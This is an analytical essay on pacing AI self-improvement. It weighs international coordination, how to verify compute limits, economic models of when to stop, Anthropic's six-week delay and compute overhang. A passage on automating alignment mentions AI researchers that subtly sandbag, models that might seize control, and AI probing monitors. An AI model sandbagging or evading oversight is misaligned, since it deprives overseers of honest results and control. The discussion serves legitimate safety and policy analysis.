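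The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter calls for neither a stop nor a pause. According to the letter, the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. The request is modest, which helps explain why so many people signed, but it leaves open who would use the tools and when.

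The two governments have at least begun to talk. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the presidents agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue would also cover how to test advanced models before release.

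Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes that agreement. None of these commitments limits how fast either country develops AI, and Trump says America opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

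The incident channel could still bring the two governments' estimates of *r* closer together if each learns promptly when the other loses control of a model. Conitzer's game suggests that closer estimates are a condition for stopping together.

American efforts to widen the lead may make such an agreement harder to reach. On November 16, three days before the summit, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries objected. Commentators in the same newspaper see American talk of slowing down as another way to contain China. Tighter controls let America stop alone for longer without losing its lead, but they also give Chinese leaders a reason to distrust an offer to stop together.

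### How anyone could check

Any joint stop needs a way to detect cheating, and large training runs are hard to hide. If an H100 chip carries out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁷ operations would need about 320,000 of them running for three months. They would draw roughly 450 megawatts, as much as a mid-sized power station produces, and need buildings and cooling equipment that satellites can see. Few companies make such chips, so governments could register each one at the factory. Inspectors could then count the chips at each site and compare the site's electricity use with the work its owner declares.

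Chips can still reach places they are barred from. Lau and colleagues describe allegations that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. A developer can also rent computing power abroad, so a country's inspectors won't see everything its companies do.

Inspectors also can't tell from electricity use what the chips are doing. AI agents that design a new model run on the same machines as agents that write code for customers. Inspectors would need to see the work itself to tell them apart, and neither companies nor governments want to show that work to a rival. Fist and colleagues therefore want faster development of verification technologies for parties that distrust each other. In principle, a sealed device could rerun a random part of the recorded work and report only whether it matches the owner's declaration.

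Random checks can catch a good deal of cheating. Dean and Larsen suggested a random sample of 30 projects. If 5 percent of a company's projects are forbidden work under a false label, a sample of that size has a 79 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 1 percent are, the chance is 26 percent with one sample and 84 percent with six. The reviewers must also recognise the forbidden work.

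Research on algorithms is harder to detect because it can require little equipment. The 16 H100s that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored can complete an experiment of 10²² operations in about 18 days, though one of 10²⁴ would take them five years. Inspectors who control the supply of chips can therefore prevent a large secret training run, but not a steady series of small experiments. Many ideas can also be worked out on paper before they need any experiment.

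A secret group would also face difficulties, since some methods that work on small models fail on large ones, and it couldn't test them at full size without being noticed. To find such a group, governments would rely mostly on whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, and noticing when well-known scientists suddenly stop publishing.

### The numerical example with a rival

Suppose the leading developer stops as soon as model C arrives and has no reaction time. Its nearest American rival reaches each model two months later, and the best Chinese developer 6.5 months later. The date at which somebody first builds model D then depends on who else stops:

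| Who stops | Who must agree | How cheating could come to light | First D, accelerating | First D, steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | – | month 10.5 | month 18 |
| The leader alone | Its own management | Staff and outside evaluators inside the company | month 12.5 | month 20 |
| All American companies, by agreement | Every leading company, and probably antitrust officials | Shared accounts of computing, with outside audits | month 17 | month 24.5 |
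| All American companies, by law | Congress and the president | The same audits, with legal powers to demand evidence | month 17 | month 24.5 |
| America and China | Both governments | Chip registers, inspections and intelligence | After the agreement ends | After the agreement ends |

If only the leader stops, stopping delays D by exactly the length of its lead. If the leader pauses for only two months, it finishes D on the same day as its American rival.

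Each pause also uses up some of a country's lead, so less is left for the next one. Suppose American law requires a six-month safety case for each model from C onwards, and the Chinese developer faces no such rule. In both versions of the example, the American leader still builds D two weeks before its Chinese rival. It then has to stop for another six months, so the rival builds E five and a half months before it does. If the Chinese developer were 13 months behind because it could no longer follow American work, the American company could complete both safety cases and still build E a month earlier.

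## What a delay costs and what it buys

A developer that stops to make a safety case gives up part of its lead, and everyone else waits longer for the benefits of its next model. The rule of stopping when the chance of disaster exceeds *c* ÷ (*c* + *L*) does not give a value for *c*, the loss from a needless stop. Researchers' estimates of how much risk people should accept to avoid such losses range from almost none to 97 percent. The researchers differ mainly in what they think people would gain from AI and what they assume would happen during the wait.

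### What people lose while they wait

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), puts the number of deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at about 170,000 a day. Superintelligent AI might prevent many of them. If it could prevent them all, and a six-week delay pushed that back by six weeks, about 7 million more people would die (42 × 170,000). But Lifland's group estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. If it sets back medical benefits by the same amount, the number of additional deaths falls to between 340,000 and 510,000.

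Even that figure is far too high, because it would be right only if AI prevented every death from the moment it arrived. Bostrom expects new treatments to need long trials and then more time to reach most of the world. A long stop could still lead to many deaths. If AI would otherwise prevent just 1 percent of deaths, a one-year delay would lead to about 620,000 more.

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still wants to slow down because he thinks the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so time can reduce it. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. In a model of the problem, the case for delay depends heavily on whether time can reduce the risk.

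### How much danger growth is worth

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, leaves it out at first. He supposes that using advanced AI makes consumption per person grow at a yearly rate *g* but carries a yearly chance *δ* of human extinction. After *T* years, consumption has grown from *c*₀ to *c*₀*e*^(*gT*), and humanity has survived with a probability of *e*^(−*δT*). If *u*(*c*) is the well-being a person gets each year from consumption *c*, people should choose the *T* that maximises

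*e*^(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*₀*e*^(*gT*)).

Running the AI slightly longer loses *δu*(*c*) and gains *gcu*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the value of one more unit of consumption. People should stop when the loss equals the gain, which is when

*u*(*c*) ÷ (*cu*′(*c*)) = *g* ÷ *δ*.

The rule compares the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, with the growth rate AI brings divided by the yearly risk. Americans value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so for them the first number is about 6. If AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, the second number is 10. People should then use the AI until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption.

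How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more, which economists express with a number called *γ*. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if *γ* is 1, a quarter as much if it is 2, and an eighth as much if it is 3.

| *γ* | Years of using the AI | Growth in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
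| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the right side falls to 5, which is below 6, so people should stop at once whatever *γ* is. Jones admits he made up both risk figures, so the results only show how sensitive the answer is to the assumed risk.

In Jones's model, the stopping point depends on the ratio of growth to yearly risk. If recursive self-improvement doubled both, people would reach the same level of consumption in half the time, having taken the same total risk. Slower progress therefore makes people safer in this model only if halving the speed cuts the yearly risk by more than half. That seems likely for self-improving AI, since faster progress leaves people less time to check each AI system, but Jones doesn't model this effect.

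He also considers a single, one-off risk and asks how large it could be before people should refuse AI altogether. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. AI might raise growth to 10 percent, or even make consumption infinite, and it might also halve the death rate:

| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
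|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When *γ* is above 1, well-being has an upper limit, so even infinite wealth adds little to an already comfortable life. That limit doesn't apply to the gains from living longer, so the case for accepting a large risk depends much more on medical advances than on economic growth.

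These figures compare using AI with never using it. Someone who would accept a 25 percent risk on those terms should still wait if a year's work could cut it to 15 percent. Jones notes that it may be best to delay until nobody can lower the risk further. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* by adding the option of pausing. After correcting an error in his code in 2025, he found that pausing is best in some of his cases.

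### How long to wait for safer AI

Bostrom makes timing the main question. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, in which the patient may do better by waiting for a more skilful surgeon but might die first. He counts only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If AI permanently gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching at once then beats never launching if

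(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33 percent.

Waiting is worthwhile only while safety improves quickly enough. On Bostrom's assumptions, people should wait as long as

yearly fall in risk > (1 − risk) ÷ 40 − 1 ÷ 1,400.

The first term on the right is the chance that someone who would have survived the launch dies during another year of waiting. The second is a small offset for the year they live in the meantime. When the risk is 20 percent, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers that risk by more than about 1.9 percentage points.

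Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and safety research removes a fixed share of what remains each year:

| Share of risk removed each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 20% |
| 10% | 8 months | 19% |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 10% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1% |

The best delay is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate rate. If progress is slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is fast, most of the safety gains come early. Bostrom finds this pattern across a wide range of assumptions, and most of the optimal delays he calculates are under ten years. If the risk is extremely high and safety research barely reduces it, the best choice is never to launch.

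The short waits depend on counting only people alive today. Someone who cares most about humanity's survival would weigh the AI risk only against the chance that something else destroys humanity during the wait. If that chance is 0.1 percent a year, and safety research again removes 20 percent of the AI risk each year, the best wait is 17 years instead of 3.2. The AI risk at launch would then be about 0.4 percent instead of 10 percent.

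In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Häggström finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom claims less than that. When he posted the paper online, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers, and in the discussion of the post he declined to argue that counting only existing people is the correct view.

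But the people who decide when to launch are alive today, and they may well choose the shorter wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* warns that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk than would be best for humanity. They would also disagree with each other, because the old, the ill and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable.

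### Whether going faster can be safer

*Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, questions whether it is safe to stop advancing technology. It assumes that the yearly risk of catastrophe depends on the level of technology, so each level adds its yearly risk multiplied by the time people spend there. A stage with a risk of 1 percent a year adds about 10 percent to the total if it lasts ten years, and about 5 percent if people pass through it twice as fast. If they stopped at that stage forever, a catastrophe would eventually be certain.

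Growth can also make later stages safer. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. The yearly risk may then rise before it falls, and faster growth brings the safer period sooner.

The result holds only if technology eventually becomes safe and everything that affects the risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate a failure of the second condition with a case in which safety improves on a fixed schedule, regardless of technological growth. Humanity then has some chance of surviving indefinitely if technology grows slowly, but none if it grows fast. RSI looks more like this case than like balanced growth, because AI research could become ten times as fast while courts, legislatures and human reviewers keep their usual pace.

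Developing new technology may also be dangerous in itself. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, doing the same experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk. But if doubling the pace quadruples the yearly risk, people face four times the yearly risk for half as long, and the total doubles. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept this point in a later version of the paper, which *Strategy* (2026) quotes, but they argue that some growth is safer than none as long as existing technology carries any risk. In the 2025 abstract, they add that the safest rate may easily be high.

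AI may be unusually hard to speed up without safety falling behind capability. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an earlier version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, cites the researcher Wei Dai's argument that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and gets less effort. The commenter also cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who thinks work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people and benefits more from extra computing power. If either is right, speeding up all AI work would widen the gap between capability and safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore have a good argument against halting technology forever, but a much weaker one against slowing RSI.

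### When to spend a limited lead

A company or country that can pause only once must choose when. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He describes today's models as an "almost endless gold mine of insight", and thinks an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

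Bostrom expects moderate safety progress until artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, then very rapid progress for some weeks or months, because researchers can test the real system and use it to help them. Progress would stay fast for about another year and then slow down. Under these assumptions, the best pause usually comes just after AGI exists and lasts for months or a few years. Bostrom summarises the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": sometimes people should even hurry to AGI so that they can spend more time with the finished system.

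He also finds that people do better if they base the length of the pause on test results. In his model, the true risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, and a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. Even before any safety work, passing one test lowers the average risk estimate from 50 to about 20 percent. But a system with a 20 percent risk passes almost as often as one with a 10 percent risk, so the test is better at identifying very risky systems than at approving low-risk ones.

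The numerical example shows what a developer could gain by saving its pause. Suppose it can afford six months, about the length of the American lead over China, and devotes them entirely to safety. The later it stops, the more its AI can help:

| Model at which the developer pauses | Safety research done, if AI speeds up all of it | Safety research done, if AI can't speed up a third of it |
|---|---|---|
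| A | 12 months | 9 months |
| B | 24 months | 12 months |
| C | 48 months | 14.4 months |
| D | 96 months | 16 months |

If AI speeds up all the work, pausing at D is worth eight times as much as pausing at A. If a third of the work still needs people, pausing at D is worth less than twice as much, and the developer has had to pass B and C with less checking.

In the accelerating version, a six-month pause would not leave enough time to check every model. If each check takes six months, people are 3 months short for B, 4.5 for C and 5.25 for D, a total of 12.75 months. A developer that saves its pause for D has only six weeks to check C before D arrives. If it reacts slowly, it could also pass the model at which it meant to stop.

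Bostrom assumes a clear gap between building AGI and using it. With recursive self-improvement there may be no such gap, so the pause would have to cover internal use from the day a model is ready. If the pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to accept another when it would help more. The best time is probably when AI can already do useful safety research but people can still reliably check and control it. Whether such a time exists depends on how much safety research AI can do.

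### Whether AI can do the safety research

Some evidence suggests that AI can do part of alignment research. In an Anthropic experiment, agents made more progress than two human researchers on supervising stronger models. But those agents were trying to raise a measurable score, and much of alignment research has no such score.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) cites an argument that alignment may be harder to automate than capabilities because some alignment tasks are "unsafe to verify". A developer can confirm that a new training method makes a model better at mathematics by training the model and testing it. But to confirm that a powerful model wouldn't seize control if it had the chance, the developer might have to give it that chance. The paper also cites Anthropic's work on how automated researchers can subtly sandbag, or do worse than they could while appearing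 to try, so a developer could mistake a flawed safety method for an honest result.

Conitzer thinks automated alignment research would be better than nothing if companies start full RSI anyway, but he calls relying on it a "Hail Mary" approach. Over the past two years, leading models have failed in new ways that he isn't sure anyone clearly foresaw. People who aren't involved in the research would find it hard to notice the next such failure. He has the impression that even enthusiasts for automated alignment don't feel ready for RSI.

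People can reduce these problems by giving AI work they know how to check, such as finding software flaws, running experiments that people have designed, or trying to get past a monitor. People would still choose the problems and make the final judgement. The last column of the table is then a better guide than the middle one, and the case for saving the whole lead until late is fairly weak.

### What Anthropic has done with its six weeks

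Anthropic's delay runs until January, so the work it can report so far is mostly still in progress. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. A hundred people do about eleven and a half person-years of work in six weeks, and the benefit will grow if they stay in their new roles.

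Much of the work concerns security. Besides fixing the 18,000 issues in its internal systems, Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, which should make them harder to steal. It is also replacing outside software with its own, partly with Claude's help. The alignment work includes improving the company's training data and environments. Before adopting a significant new algorithm, Anthropic now assesses whether the resulting model would be safe and easy to monitor.

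This is useful preparation, and some of it takes time that staff would otherwise spend on capabilities. But Anthropic has mostly listed activities, without showing how much more reliably aligned its next model will be or how much harder it will be to steal.

The delay also seems to have had a fairly small downside, since it should barely postpone AI's benefits. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced it, though investors already knew about a delay of more than a month. Moving the staff may be a larger sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) lists it among several sacrifices that make this more than a delay. A modest gain in security could therefore justify the six weeks, but their small downside doesn't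 show how large the downside of a year-long halt would be.

### Whether progress catches up after a pause

During a long pause, chips and ideas can pile up unused, creating what is called an overhang. Bostrom warns that developers might make explosive progress once the pause ends, which could be riskier than steady progress throughout. People would also have missed the chance to learn from the weaker models in between.

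The size of the overhang depends on what the pause covers. Suppose computing power triples every year and algorithms become three times as efficient. After a two-year ban on large training runs alone, developers could start with a run that uses 9 × 9 = 81 times the effective compute of the last one. If the ban also stopped research on algorithms, the factor would be 9, from the extra chips. If it froze the supply of chips too, there would be no overhang. After a six-week ban, the factor would be only about 1.3, even if work on chips and algorithms continued.

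Supporters of a pause can reply that the overhang does not put developers ahead, because without the ban they would have reached the same 81-fold increase by the same date and probably found better methods along the way. People still gain two years to prepare. The remaining danger is that the increase comes in one step, which governments could prevent by limiting how much larger each new run may be. If each run could have at most four times the effective size of the last, developers would need four steps to use up the overhang, with time to test a model after each.

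That reply works only if someone can still enforce the limit when the pause ends. If an international agreement collapses in a crisis, developers may use everything they have at once, which is why Forethought worries about Plan A's growing stock of chips. A pause that might collapse should therefore restrict both chips and research from the start, even though this makes it more expensive.

The accelerating version of the numerical example shows how quickly an overhang can build up. Suppose the developer is banned from training new models for six months after C arrives, but its staff continue other research with C's help at a quarter of the usual speed. They complete 6 × 8 ÷ 4 = 12 months' worth of research, which is all that D needs. D then arrives at month 15, as soon as the ban ends, and E arrives about three weeks later. If the ban had also stopped the research, D would have arrived at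 month 16.5. In the steady version, the same 12 months' worth is only a quarter of what D needs, so D arrives four and a half months after the ban ends.
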